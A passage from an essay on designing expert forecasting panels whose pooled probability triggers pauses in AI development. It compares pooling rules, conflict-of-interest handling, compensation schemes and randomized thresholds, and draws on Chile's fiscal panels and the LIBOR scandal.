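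Still, Chile's record offers some support for exclusion. Fuentes and colleagues agree that the rule worked flawlessly during the copper boom, when the temptation to spend was greatest, and that it kept spending much steadier than revenue. Frankel partly credits the governments of the time, which saved more than the law required. Most likely, the panels helped a government that wanted to save resist pressure, but did much less to restrain governments that wanted to spend.

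AI regulators would find Chile's arrangement harder to copy, because developers hold much of the evidence. Chile's experts can look up the copper price and growth figures for themselves, so they lose little by working outside the ministry.

### Evidence without a number

Regulators can keep some of the insiders' knowledge without counting their forecasts. The first way is to let insiders give evidence but no probability. The International Agency for Research on Cancer does something similar when it decides whether a substance causes cancer. It can invite specialists who have a conflict of interest to share what they know with the working group, but they take no part in the evaluation.

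On an AI panel, a developer's engineer could explain how a test worked, what the model did and which results surprised her team, and the outsiders would then make their own forecasts. She could still slip in an opinion, for instance by saying that nobody on her team was worried. The chair can limit this by asking for facts that others can check, such as the full record of a test. She can also choose which facts to mention. Restricting her to evidence also excludes some of what she knows, because an experienced engineer may have a feeling about how a model behaves that she can express only as a numerical forecast.

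### A separate panel for insiders

Another option is to have insiders forecast on a separate panel and publish the results without letting them trigger anything. After a few dozen questions had resolved, regulators would know whether insiders forecast better than outsiders, at least when little depends on the forecast. LEAP's highlights lack this comparison. If developers' own staff put a risk at 30 percent while the outsiders put it at 12, the outsiders would also have good reason to reconsider their estimate, because the staff would be arguing against their own interest.

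Even without a vote, insiders could prevent a pause if outsiders read their forecast and moved toward it. Suppose the nine honest members of the panel of ten, who average 21.7 percent, learn that the insiders have published a forecast of 4 percent. If each of them moves just a tenth of the way toward it, their mean drops to 19.9 percent and the pause doesn't begin.

Publishing the insiders' forecast only after the outsiders have submitted theirs would keep it from influencing them, but only for one round. If the panel forecasts every month, the outsiders will have seen the insiders' last forecast before they make their next one. That may be a good thing if the insiders are honest, but if they aren't, their forecasts can still affect the result by influencing the outsiders, even though the regulator has excluded those forecasts from the formula.

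### Stepping aside question by question

Panelists can instead recuse themselves only from questions in which they have a stake. An employee of an AI developer would skip questions about her employer's models, where her interest is strongest, but would still contribute her knowledge to questions about power grid incidents or chip supply.

Recusal works well when each forecaster's stake is narrow, but AI developers' stakes rarely are. A panel of ten might have two employees from each of five competing companies. On a question about one company's model, its two employees would step aside, leaving eight forecasters who all work for rivals that may gain if the company has to pause. On a question about pausing the whole industry, all ten would have to step aside.

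The pooled forecast will also change as panelists join or leave. If the forecaster who believes 12 percent steps aside from the original panel, the mean rises from 22 to 23.1 percent, and if the one who believes 32 percent steps aside instead, it falls to 20.9. A panelist with a low estimate who wanted a pause could therefore declare a conflict of interest and withdraw, raising the mean without submitting a false forecast. To prevent this, an official should decide who steps aside before anyone submits a forecast.

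### Influence from outside the panel

People who are barred from forecasting can still try to influence the forecasts, even without contacting the forecasters, by changing what the forecasters have to assume. Frankel gives an example from the United States, where the Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of proposed laws. Politicians have passed tax cuts with an official end date while saying publicly that they intended to extend them. The office's independence didn't help, because it had to take the law as written and so forecast a limited loss of revenue. An AI developer could likewise publish a plan to release a model with strict safeguards, wait for the panel to forecast a low risk on that basis, and then drop the safeguards.

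A government can also influence a panel through its policies, without any dishonesty. La Tercera's *Expertos que integran el comité del PIB tendencial anticipan alza para 2027* (2026) reports that members of Chile's growth panel expected to raise their estimates partly because of the government's own economic reform. They may have been right about the reform. But if a government promises growth, and the panel that guides its spending believes the promise, the government regains some of the influence it gave up.

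A developer can also try to influence individual panelists by offering them research money, inviting them to conferences or hinting at future jobs. It can criticize them in public until the more cautious ones resign. Frankel suggests giving panelists the kind of legal protection against dismissal that central bank governors often have. This would stop a government from firing them, but it wouldn't prevent companies from offering them jobs.

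Anonymity offers some protection. Chile publishes each expert's reasoning without a name. If an AI panel also kept individual forecasts anonymous, a developer that paid for a low forecast couldn't check that it had received one, much as a secret ballot makes it hard to buy votes. But journalists and rivals couldn't track a panelist's forecasts either, and they are the people most likely to notice that her forecasts changed after she accepted a grant.

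### Choosing the panel

Once interested parties are barred from forecasting, their best way to influence the result is to influence who gets chosen to forecast. Suppose 20 people qualify for a panel of ten, and each of the original ten estimates is the honest view of two of them. The mean of all 20 is 22 percent. An official who picks the ten lowest gets a panel that averages 17.4 percent, and one who picks the ten highest gets 26.6 percent. Those averages differ by 9.2 points, while the employee's lie moved the mean by only 2.4.

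The official can look up many experts' opinions in advance, because they have published them. In Chile, the finance ministry's budget office announced the latest 15 new names for the panels in July 2026, Diario Financiero reported. The copper panel draws on mining companies and financial firms as well as universities, so even in Chile, independence means independence from the government, not from everyone with an interest in the economy.

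A random draw would remove most of this power. If the regulator drew ten of the 20 by lot, the panel's mean would fall to 20 or below only about 7 percent of the time. A larger panel would reduce that chance further.

Someone still has to decide who is eligible for the draw. Requiring every panelist to have trained a large AI model would favor people from developers, including former employees who have sold their shares but still have friends at the company. Requiring a strong forecasting record would favor generalists, whose estimate of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament was about an eighth of the specialists'. Both requirements sound like neutral tests of competence, so a lobbyist could defend either one without mentioning the forecast she wants.

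Developers and advocates can abuse the exclusion rule to remove forecasters they disagree with. A developer could offer a critic a research grant or a short consulting contract, which would give her a conflict of interest if she accepted. An advocate could search a skeptic's past for a forgotten payment from a technology company. Regulators could make this harder by fixing the list of eligible people before each term, requiring panelists to refuse new money from interested parties until the term ends, and choosing any replacements by lot.

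## Letting them in with limited weight

Organizers can also keep interested forecasters on the panel but limit their influence on the result. An insider who slants her forecast may still be more accurate than an honest outsider, and organizers want to use some of what she knows without letting her control the trigger.

Some limits apply to everyone on the panel, so nobody has to decide who counts as interested. This avoids arguments about old shares, friendships and consulting contracts, and it keeps the pool of forecasters large in a field with few experts. If a developer has to pause, it also can't complain that its engineers had no say.

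### One liar, then two

In the panel of ten, a pause begins if the pooled forecast is above 20 percent. The table shows what happens under several pooling rules when one or both of the forecasters who believe the probability is 25 percent report 1 percent instead.

| Pooling rule | All honest | One reports 1 | Both report 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22 | 19.6 | 17.2 |
| Median | 22.5 | 21 | 19 |
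| Mean without the highest and lowest | 22 | 20.4 | 17.4 |
| Mean without the two highest and two lowest | 22.2 | 20.5 | 18.3 |

With one liar, only the plain mean fails. With two, every rule in the table fails.

A mean that leaves out the extremes is a trimmed mean. It limits the effect of a false report but doesn't remove it, even when the organizers throw that report away. If everyone is honest, they drop the 12 and the 32. If one forecaster reports 1 instead of 25, they drop her 1 and the 32, so the 12 goes back into the average in place of her honest 25. The trimmed mean falls by 13/8, or about 1.6 points. (The forecaster who believes 28 could do slightly more damage. If she reports 1, the trimmed mean is exactly 20, which isn't above the threshold.)

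### How two people can flip a median

Statisticians like the median because it tolerates a lot of bad data. Whatever four of the ten forecasters report, the median stays between the lowest and highest reports of the other six. A single report can pull the mean outside that range.

But keeping the median within the honest range doesn't help when that range includes the threshold. The honest estimates run from 12 to 32 percent, so a median of 19 percent is well within the range and still prevents the pause. A median trigger works much like a vote on whether the risk is above 20 percent. The honest panel would vote six to four that it is, and if two of the six changed sides, the pause would not be triggered.

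They don't have to lie by much, either. If the two forecasters who believe 25 both lower their reports by the same whole number of points, bringing the result below 20 takes 11 points each under the plain mean, 9 under the trimmed mean (dropping one report at each end), and only 6 under the median. The forecasters who believe 22 and 23 could also bring the median below 20 by both reporting 19. Under the panel's payment rule, those lies would cost them an expected $0.90 and $1.60.

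The median therefore protects well against one person who reports something absurd, but poorly against two people near the threshold who report something plausible.

### What Moulin proved

A theorem in economics seems to favor the median. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered people voting on a single number, such as a tax rate. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favorite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it. If the voters report their favorites and the median wins, nobody can gain by misreporting. A voter whose favorite is above the median changes nothing by reporting a still higher number, and reporting one below the median can only move the result further from her favorite.

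Moulin also showed that every efficient rule with this property that treats voters alike takes the median of their votes and a smaller number of fixed votes. The organizers can choose the fixed votes to make a trigger easier or harder to fire. If they add three votes of 100 percent to the panel of ten, the median is above 20 whenever at least four forecasters report more than 20. The two employees who believe 25 could then no longer stop the pause by themselves, but four advocates could start one that the other six thought unnecessary.

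The theorem does help with one kind of exaggeration. Suppose the forecaster whose true estimate is 32 wants the pooled forecast to be as close to 32 as possible. Under the mean, she should report 100, which raises the result to 28.8, but under the median she gains nothing by exaggerating.

However, the theorem is about what people want, whereas a panel is meant to collect what they believe. An employee with a bonus at stake may want the pooled forecast to be as low as possible. Her favorite number is then 0, so the theorem implies only that she can't do better than to report 0.

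The theorem also doesn't show that a median combines people's information well. Suppose ten forecasters all start at 10 percent, and each sees a different, independent warning sign that raises her estimate to 22 percent. Someone who had seen all ten signs would put the risk above 99 percent, but the median of the forecasters' honest reports is 22 percent.

### Capping a group's share

If organizers know who is interested, they can give the whole group a fixed share of the weight. Let w be that share, O the other forecasters' average and G the group's average. The pooled forecast is

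(1 − w)O + wG.

Suppose the two forecasters whose honest forecast is 25 work for developers, and the organizers give them a combined 5 percent of the weight. The other eight forecasts average 21.25. If both employees report 1, the pooled forecast is 20.2 and the pause still begins. If their combined weight were 10 percent, the pooled forecast would be 19.2 and the pause wouldn't begin.

With a 5 percent cap, the employees can decide the outcome only when the others' average is close to the threshold. They can stop a pause if the others average 21 or less, and start one if the others average 16 or more. With two ordinary votes out of ten, they could stop a pause whenever the others averaged 25 or less. If they were advocates instead, they could start one almost regardless of what the others thought, because two reports of 100 would add 20 points to the average.

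The cap also limits what honest insiders can contribute. Suppose the two employees have seen an alarming test and both report 60, while the other eight forecasters know nothing about it and average 15. If the two employees together get 5 percent of the weight, their warning raises the pooled forecast only to 17.3. If all ten forecasters were weighted equally, the pooled forecast would reach 24 and start the pause.

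Organizers could cap the weight of forecasts from developers' employees only when those forecasts are lower than the outsiders', since a warning deserves more trust when it comes from someone who would lose money by it. But organizers would need to know which outcome each forecaster prefers, and they often won't know this for a rival's employee or a laboratory's safety researcher.

### Weights earned by accuracy

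Organizers can give more weight to people who have forecast well, instead of limiting people's weight based on who they are. This rewards knowledge wherever it comes from and gives insiders a reason to be honest on ordinary questions. However, someone can build a good record on minor questions and still skew their forecast on an important one.

Suppose the employee has predicted benchmark scores and release dates so well that she has 30 percent of the weight, and the other nine share the rest equally. She can now stop the pause by reporting 16 instead of 25, at an expected cost of $8.10. With an equal vote, she had to report 4, a much more conspicuous lie with an expected cost of $44.10.

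*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a more careful version for websites that recommend films or books, where sellers may post false ratings. The system records how much each rating improved or worsened the previous prediction. It caps the harm a rater can do on the next item at the good she has done so far, plus a small allowance. Someone with a limited number of accounts therefore can't do more than a fixed amount of net damage, no matter how many items she rates. A rater who wants the most influence has to earn it by rating honestly.

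But Resnick and Sami limit net damage across all items, not damage on any single item. That is sensible on a film website, where one bad recommendation does little harm. In a forecast trigger, one question may matter more than all the others combined. Suppose the employee's honest forecasts each improved the panel's Brier score by 0.002. Lowering the pooled forecast from 22% to 19.6% would worsen the score by 0.038 if the event happened. About 20 honest forecasts would earn her enough influence to do this, and the system would record the damage only after the disaster.

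The design also discards some good information. A lucky guesser looks like an expert until she has made many forecasts, so the system has to limit the influence of both at first. Resnick and Sami prove that any system with the same protection must sometimes discard a similar amount of honest information. Newcomers to an AI panel would have little influence until enough questions had resolved, even if they had just left a laboratory and knew more than anyone else.

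### Allies, opponents and shared mistakes

People who can't move the result enough by themselves can bring allies. One extra forecaster who reports 0 lowers the mean of the original panel to exactly 20, which is enough to prevent the pause. Preventing it takes two such allies if the panel uses the mean without the highest and lowest forecasts, and three if it uses the median. A cap on a group's total weight would stop this, but only if the organizers know that the new forecasters belong to the group.

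A company could easily create allies for its AI forecaster by entering dozens of slightly different systems. Resnick and Sami prove that no useful recommender can withstand an attacker with unlimited false identities, because to do so it would have to ignore everyone. So organizers who open a panel to the public need to check who controls each entry.

Whether developers and advocates cancel each other out depends on their honest estimates and on the pooling rule. Suppose the two forecasters who believe 25 work for developers and report 1, while the two who believe 28 and 32 are campaigners and report 100. The mean rises to 31.2, but the median falls to 19, because the campaigners were already above the median and the developers' employees moved from above it to below it. These four lies start a pause if organizers use the mean and prevent one if they use the median.

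No rule that stays within the range of the reports can correct a mistake that everyone shares. In the earlier example, a developer hid a worrying test and so lowered every forecast by three points. The trimmed mean would then be 19, the same as the mean, and the median would be 19.5. A robust rule may make things worse if one honest forecaster has noticed the problem. Suppose nine forecasters report 15 and an insider who has seen the test reports 90. The mean is 22.5, so the pause begins. The median and the trimmed mean are both 15, the same as they would be without her report.

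### Theory with liars in it

Most research on pooling forecasts still assumes that the forecasters are honest. The experts have no strategic motives in the model from *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017), which started much of the recent work, and *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) treats disagreements as honest differences between specialists. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists experts who want to influence the pooled forecast among its open questions. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that research is starting to move away from the assumption of honesty.

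*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) treats this problem most directly. In its model, some experts are honest and others lie. The honest experts are equally accurate, and each reports only "high" or "low". The liars know the truth, see the honest reports and can coordinate. Guo and Kong look for the rule for combining reports that has the smallest worst-case increase in error over someone who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how they relate to the truth.

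If error means the absolute distance from the truth, the best rule is a trimmed mean. With at most k liars, the organizers drop k reports from each end and average the rest. If seven of ten experts report "high" and one may be lying, the organizers drop one "high" and one "low", which leaves six "high" reports out of eight, or 75 percent.

This works only while liars are fairly rare. Suppose the event has a 50 percent chance of happening and each honest expert is right 80 percent of the time. Guo and Kong's formula then gives a worst-case extra error of 20 percentage points with no liars, 22.5 if one expert in ten lies, 27 if two in ten do and 35 if three in ten do. When liars make up 37.5 percent of the panel, the extra error reaches 50 points, which is no better than always answering 50 percent. The organizers also need to know roughly how many liars there are, and a wrong guess adds to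 the error.

A forecast trigger needs a probability, for which Guo and Kong prefer squared error, the measure used in the Brier score. The best rule then depends on how common the event is and how often honest experts report "high" when it is coming and when it isn't. If the organizers know none of this, no rule has a better worst case than always answering 50 percent, even if every expert is honest. Guo and Kong tested their rules on image classifiers, whose accuracy they could estimate from thousands of labeled pictures. There haven't been thousands of AI disasters from which to estimate experts' accuracy in the same way.

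Their most discouraging result applies when experts can report any probability. Suppose one expert knows the truth and the rest know nothing. She reports 100 percent, they report 50, and a single liar reports 0. If the truth were the opposite, the expert would report 0 and the liar 100, so the organizers would see the same set of reports. In the worst case, they can do no better than 50 percent. The main argument for including AI insiders is that a few of them may know something crucial, which is the situation where one liar can do the most harm.

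Organizers can improve the combined forecast by asking more questions. According to *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025), pooling ordinary forecasts is, in the worst case, only a constant factor better than picking one forecaster at random, but suitable extra questions can improve the result drastically. The paper also finds that strategic forecasters will answer truthfully in equilibrium, meaning that each does best by being honest when the others are honest too. A bonus that depends on the pause could still give a forecaster a separate reason to lie.

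### Why the rule must come first

The choice of pooling rule can decide the result even when everyone is honest. Because each forecaster may have seen only part of the evidence, some organizers extremize the pooled forecast, which means pushing it further from one half. They usually do this by multiplying the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by a number greater than one. If the panel's mean is 22 percent, the odds are 0.282. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 is the same as raising the odds to the power of 1.5, which gives 0.150, or a probability of about 13 percent. A mean of 22 percent would trigger a pause set at 20 percent, but the extremized forecast doesn't. The mean would have to be above about 28 percent for the extremized forecast to pass 20 percent.

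There are good reasons to extremize. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* finds that averaging forecasts and then extremizing in a simple way is robust when the error is the squared distance from the truth. But one half is an odd starting point for a rare event. If forecasters would have said 5 percent before seeing any evidence, 22 percent is a sign of alarming evidence, and organizers should push the forecast up. Applying the same factor of 1.5 from a starting point of 5 percent gives about 40 percent.

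An organizer who has seen the panel's forecast of 22 can therefore turn it into 13 or 40 and defend either figure. She can also choose whether to average the probabilities or the log-odds. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* explains that averaging probabilities suits forecasters who share much of their evidence, while averaging log-odds suits those with independent evidence. Averaging the log-odds gives 21.4 for the honest panel but 16.1 if one forecaster reports 1 instead of 25, so this method is more vulnerable to a single lie than any rule in the table.

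The organizers should therefore publish the whole formula, including any extremizing factor and its starting point, before anyone submits a forecast. They should also set the threshold for that specific formula, since 20 percent means something different under each formula.

### LIBOR

Banks used a trimmed mean for decades to set the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), which was supposed to show what they paid to borrow from each other without collateral. According to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on it.

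Every business day, each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow just before 11 a.m. The calculation agent dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest. The banks were interested forecasters because they owned derivatives whose value changed with the result.

In June 2012, the CFTC (2012), the American derivatives regulator, fined Barclays $200 million for false reports and attempted manipulation. It found that from 2005 to 2007, and occasionally until 2009, Barclays traders had asked the employees who made the submissions for rates that would help their trading positions. The employees often agreed. Some traders also worked with traders at other banks to influence Euribor, LIBOR's euro equivalent. In a 2014 order against Lloyds and HBOS, the CFTC found actual as well as attempted manipulation.

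Barclays also had a reputational reason to lie, because a bank that admitted paying high rates during the financial crisis looked weak. Senior managers told the submitters to stay close to the other banks' rates, even though Barclays believed those rates were too low. One submitter replied that he would comply "reluctantly, gradually and artificially". If the other banks' submissions were too low, trimming couldn't correct the average and would have discarded the most honest reports.

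*Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) showed that one bank could move the rate a little even if the agent discarded its submission. VoxEU's *LIBOR scandal and reform* repeats the view that manipulation required many banks with similar positions to coordinate, but that was true only of larger shifts. Eisl and colleagues give the example of the Australian dollar rate on 29 June 2012, when seven banks submitted and the agent dropped the highest and lowest. If the lowest bank had matched the highest instead, a submission of 4.03 percent would have replaced one of 3.99 among the five that counted, raising the rate by 0.8 basis points, or 0.008 percentage points.

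They also calculated how far banks could have moved each rate on average between 2005 and 2012, in basis points:

| Rate | Banks on the panel | One bank | Three banks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 | 3.47 |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

These shifts are tiny, but in September 2008 Deutsche Bank calculated that it could gain or lose €68 million for each basis point. Eisl and his co-authors found that using the median would have reduced the effect of manipulation by about a third, and that larger panels also helped. Choosing one bank's submission at random wouldn't have reduced the average effect.

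An AI trigger is in one respect easier to protect than LIBOR. A bank could profit from any shift in LIBOR, but a developer gains only if the forecast crosses the threshold. If every honest estimate in the panel of ten were ten points higher, the same two employees could report 1 and the pause would still start, whether the panel used the mean, the median or the trimmed mean.

Shading turned out to be hard to punish. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), the court quashed the convictions of two former traders. A bank's submission was an opinion, often chosen from a range of defensible rates. Tom Hayes admitted trying to get submitters to choose numbers within that range that helped his trades, but denied seeking rates they didn't genuinely believe. The court held that the judge was wrong to tell the jury that any commercial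 motive made a submission dishonest, and that the jury should have decided whether the submissions were genuine opinions. It added that a properly directed jury would have had ample evidence to convict Hayes. An AI forecaster could make a similar defense. If she thinks anything from 15 to 30 percent is reasonable, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that her report of 16 percent was a lie.

The Wheatley Review recommended reforming LIBOR rather than replacing it. It called for a new administrator, legal regulation of submissions, and more banks on the panels. Banks would have to support their submissions with records of real transactions, and the administrator would stop publishing rates for which there were too few transactions. The administrator would also withhold individual submissions for three months, making it harder for colluding banks to check on each other.

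These changes couldn't solve the shortage of transactions. The Wheatley Review's discussion paper had already noted that banks relied increasingly on expert judgment because they rarely lent to each other in this way any more. The FCA explains that British regulators questioned in 2017 whether LIBOR could continue, and that the last rates ended on 30 September 2024. Regulation Tomorrow's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) reports that financial markets had moved to rates that use more robust data. AI regulators can't make the same switch because no market records the risk of a disaster.

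## Compensating forecasters and randomizing the trigger

Organizers who worry about an interested forecaster can try to remove her reason to lie instead of limiting her vote. They can pay her enough to cancel her stake, or bring chance into the trigger so that her report has less effect on it. Either way, they don't have to judge whose opinion is biased. (Neither method corrects sincere bias.)

### How far a forecaster will shade

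In the panel of ten, the employee could work out exactly how low a forecast to report because she knew the threshold and the other reports. A forecaster who is unsure of them can only change the chance of a pause. Suppose this chance rises evenly from 0 to 100 percent as the pooled forecast moves through a band of width w. The band can come from her own uncertainty, or the organizers can build it into the rule.

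Suppose also that the trigger uses the mean of n forecasts, that the forecaster loses B if it fires, and that the organizers subtract k times her squared error from her fee. If she reports s below her true estimate, the mean falls by s/n and the chance of a pause falls by s/(nw), which is worth Bs/(nw) to her. The lie also raises her expected penalty by ks². Her net gain is

Bs/(nw) − ks²,

which is largest when

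s = B/(2knw).

As before, this assumes that the pause doesn't change whether the event happens.

If a forecaster on a panel of ten would lose $1 million, and the band is 10 percentage points wide, the organizers need to set k at $10 million to limit her shading to five points. An honest forecaster who puts the event's probability at 25 percent would then expect to lose $1.875 million to the penalty, and would lose $5.625 million if the event happened. Her fee would have to cover the expected loss, and few people could risk losing $5.625 million.

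A bigger panel doesn't lower the total cost. With 100 forecasters instead of 10, each has a tenth of the influence, so a k of $1 million is enough, but there are ten times as many people to pay. The total, n times k, is $100 million in both cases. If organizers can't afford to raise k, they can try to reduce B by compensating forecasters or increase w by randomizing the trigger.

### Boutilier's compensation rule

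Boutilier proposes subtracting from an expert's pay whatever she gains from the decision. In his example, the weather forecaster would lose from her fee the value to her of the mayor renting her relative's banquet hall. In symbols, the organizers pay

C(r, x) = S(r, x) − b(d, x),

where r is her report, x is the outcome, S is a proper scoring rule, d is the decision they take, and b is what that decision is worth to her. She receives C from the organizers and b from the decision, so b cancels out and she is left with S. Boutilier proves that no other form works. A compensation rule makes honesty the best policy if and only if it equals a proper score minus her gain from the decision, and it makes honesty the only best policy if and only if the score is strictly proper.

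For the employee with a $5,000 bonus at stake, b is −$5,000 if a pause begins and zero otherwise. Subtracting b therefore means paying her $5,000 if the pause begins. Because this makes up for the lost bonus, lying would only lower her expected score.

Compensation works even if the forecaster doesn't know the threshold, because the organizers can promise to adjust her pay for whichever decision they eventually make. Unlike a scoring rule alone, compensation also removes an employee's financial reason to hide a worrying test or lobby for an override, because she loses nothing from a pause.

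Instead of paying her for a pause, the organizers could create the same incentives by charging her $5,000 whenever a pause doesn't begin. But she would probably refuse to take part. Boutilier sets out two participation conditions. Let G(p) be the score that an honest forecaster expects when she believes p, and let b(d, p) be the value to her that she then expects from decision d.

Weak participation means her expected compensation is never negative, so G(p) must be at least b(d, p) for the decision that follows from her forecast. Strong participation means she can't do better by staying away, even if she expects the organizers to make her favorite decision without her, so G(p) must be at least b(d, p) for every decision they might make.

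Paying the employee $5,000 if there is a pause meets both conditions, because her expected score is at least $750 and no decision is worth more than zero to her. Charging her if there is no pause meets neither condition.

Strong participation can require payments as large as the gap between the expert's best and worst outcomes. Boutilier therefore advises decision-makers to consult experts who share their interests, who have little at stake, or whom they can force to take part. A regulator could force participation by making forecasts a condition of a license to train large models.

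In some prediction markets, each forecaster pays the previous one and the organizer pays only the last, which keeps the organizer's cost low. Boutilier finds that this arrangement fails when forecasters care about the decision, and that the organizer's subsidy then grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

### When organizers misjudge the stake

Organizers will rarely know b exactly. Suppose they know how much the expert values each decision under each outcome to within a range no wider than δ. Boutilier proves that if they use any estimates within those ranges, she can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The worst case is when their estimates for two decisions are off by δ in opposite directions. If they instead use the same relative point in every range, such as the midpoint, she can gain at most δ.

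Suppose the organizers know only that the employee would lose between $4,000 and $6,000 from a pause. Then δ is $2,000, and a uniform rule leaves her at most that much to gain by preventing a pause. If they pay her $5,000 for a pause and know that she loses nothing without one, the most she can gain is $1,000. The shading formula still applies, with this remaining gain in place of B. With ten forecasters and a 10-point band, limiting her shading to five points would require a k of $10,000, compared with $50,000 if they paid her nothing for the pause.

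The band matters because if she knew the threshold and the other reports, she could win the whole $1,000 with one lie. With k at $10,000, she could gain by lying by up to 32 points. Boutilier points out that the damage is limited when the decision is close, because a decision-maker at the threshold is indifferent between acting and waiting. He suggests making the penalty for error steepest near the threshold, where a lie can change the decision.

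The same method works much less well for a developer that would lose about $1 billion from a pause. Suppose auditors put the loss between $900 million and $1.1 billion, and the regulator promises $1 billion in compensation. The developer may still have $100 million to gain by preventing a pause. Limiting its shading to five percentage points would require a k of $1 billion. If the developer then honestly reported 25 percent and the event happened, it would owe about $560 million. Without compensation, the potential gain, k and the payment owed would each be ten times as large.

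The auditors would also have to rely on the developer's own accounts and plans, which gives the developer a reason to exaggerate the cost of a pause. If it convinces them that a pause would cost $1.5 billion when the true cost is $1 billion, it makes $500 million from being paused and has an incentive to raise its forecast.

An employer can offset any compensation the organizers pay its employee, though paying her looks far cheaper than compensating the employer. With these numbers, lying by five points in her forecast lowers the chance of a pause by five percentage points, which is worth $50 million to a company with $1 billion at stake. The company could offer her a promotion worth many times the $5,000 that the organizers paid.

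### Hidden stakes

Asking forecasters what they have at stake seems the obvious solution. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, first shows that if organizers ask only for a probability and want honesty to be the best policy for everyone, the decision can't depend on the forecast at all. This result assumes that forecasters may have either of two stakes, and that a person with either stake could hold any belief.

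To see why, suppose a pause would cost one forecaster $5,000 and another $6,000. Let x(p) be the chance of a pause after a report of p. Both face the same payments, so if both honestly report p, the second expects to earn $1,000 × x(p) less. If their shared belief rises slightly, each gains almost nothing by adjusting her report, because it was already her best one. Her expected income changes only because she puts more weight on what she receives if the event happens, and that change is the same for both. The gap between them, $1,000 × x(p), therefore stays constant, so x(p) must be the same for every p.

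The result holds however close the two stakes are. Cowgill rules out perfect honesty, but Boutilier shows that the forecaster gains little by lying when uncertainty about the stake is small. Organizers can therefore ignore the theorem if they know the stake to within a dollar, but not if they have no idea how much the forecaster minds a pause.

Cowgill then lets the contract depend on the expert's stake as well as her belief. In his main example, a manager has her own reasons for wanting her firm to expand and knows more about demand than the firm does. The best contract here charges her a fixed amount if the firm expands and demand turns out to be low, and nothing otherwise. She asks for the expansion only when it is worth more to her than the charge she expects to pay.

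An AI regulator could similarly charge a developer $10 billion if it continued and a disaster followed. A developer that would gain $1 billion by continuing would do so only if it thought the risk was below 10 percent. The regulator would pay nothing for a pause, and wouldn't need to know what would have happened if the developer had continued. But a developer with $3 billion to gain would continue at any risk up to 30 percent, so the decision would depend on profits as well as danger. The charge would also fail to deter a developer that the disaster would bankrupt anyway.

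Some other decision rules need extra payments, which Cowgill calls implementation rent, to keep experts honest. In a variant of his example, the managers who most want to expand are also the most optimistic, as employees with many shares might be. In that case, the firm earns about 7 percent more by using a slightly worse decision rule that avoids the extra payments.

Boutilier was less hopeful about asking experts for both their stakes and their beliefs. His preliminary results suggested that experts wouldn't generally report both truthfully if the decision-maker always took the best action given the forecast. The two findings are compatible because Cowgill's designer commits to a rule in advance and may accept a worse decision to save on payments. A regulator who insists on pausing whenever the risk exceeds 20 percent is closer to Boutilier's case.

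### Should a regulator pay a company it has paused?

The public might well object if a regulator paid a company $1 billion because its work had become too dangerous. There is a loose precedent in farming, where governments often pay for animals slaughtered to contain a disease, partly so that farmers will report outbreaks. But unlike the developer, who built the model, the farmer usually didn't create the disease.

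A more serious objection is that full compensation removes a reason to be careful. Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion in a pause, and a $100 million safeguard would lower the chance of a pause by 20 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $200 million to the developer, so it builds it. If the regulator covers the whole loss, the safeguard no longer saves the developer any money. If the regulator covers only 40 percent, the safeguard is still worth $120 million to the developer, more than it costs, and the developer shades its forecast 40 percent less. Partial compensation is therefore easier to defend than full compensation, but it leaves most of the shading in place.

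The industry could fund the compensation through a fixed annual levy on developers. Paused developers would collect from the fund, so the payment would work like insurance. If the regulator instead collected the levy only after a pause, and every company was paused, the companies would be paying for their own compensation and would again have a financial stake in whether a pause is triggered.

Non-monetary stakes are even harder to compensate. A campaigner who believes a pause would save thousands of lives gains from the pause, so the rule would have to charge her if it begins or pay her if it doesn't. She might refuse any sum in place of those lives. Someone who has publicly predicted a disaster might accept money for looking foolish if it doesn't happen, but the organizers couldn't tell how much. If their estimates of a forecaster's stake range from $1,000 to $1 million, a promise that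 the forecaster can gain at most the width of that range is a weak guarantee.

### A threshold with chance in it

Organizers who can't measure or repay a stake can still make the trigger less sensitive to any one report. They could let the chance of a pause rise evenly from zero at a pooled forecast of 15 percent to certainty at 25 percent, instead of starting a pause whenever the forecast is above 20 percent. This builds the band of width w into the rule, and widening the band reduces shading.

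It also causes more wrong decisions. Suppose pausing is the right decision when the honest pooled forecast is above 20 percent and the wrong one when it is below, and that this forecast is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 40 percent. The rule is wrong half the time at 20 percent and never at the edges of the band, so within the band it is wrong a quarter of the time on average. The table uses the earlier forecaster, with $1 million at stake, ten people on the panel, and k set to $10 million.

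| Band | Her shading | How much she lowers the chance of a pause | Wrong decisions with honest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 to 22.5% | 10 points | 20 points | 3.1% |
| 15 to 25% | 5 points | 5 points | 6.3% |
| 10 to 30% | 2.5 points | 1.3 points | 12.5% |
| 0 to 40% | 1.25 points | 0.3 points | 25% |

The third column applies when the pooled forecast is well inside the band. Doubling the width halves her shading and cuts its effect on the decision to a quarter, but it doubles the number of wrong decisions. The additional mistakes are also worse, because they happen further from the threshold, where the right choice is clearer. The first doubling looks worthwhile, since it removes most of her influence and adds three wrong decisions in a hundred. The last doubling barely reduces her influence and adds 12.5 wrong decisions in a hundred.

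Research on classifiers finds a similar trade-off when people alter their data to get a better result. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) compares the efficiency lost through randomness with the efficiency gained when people have less reason to alter their data.

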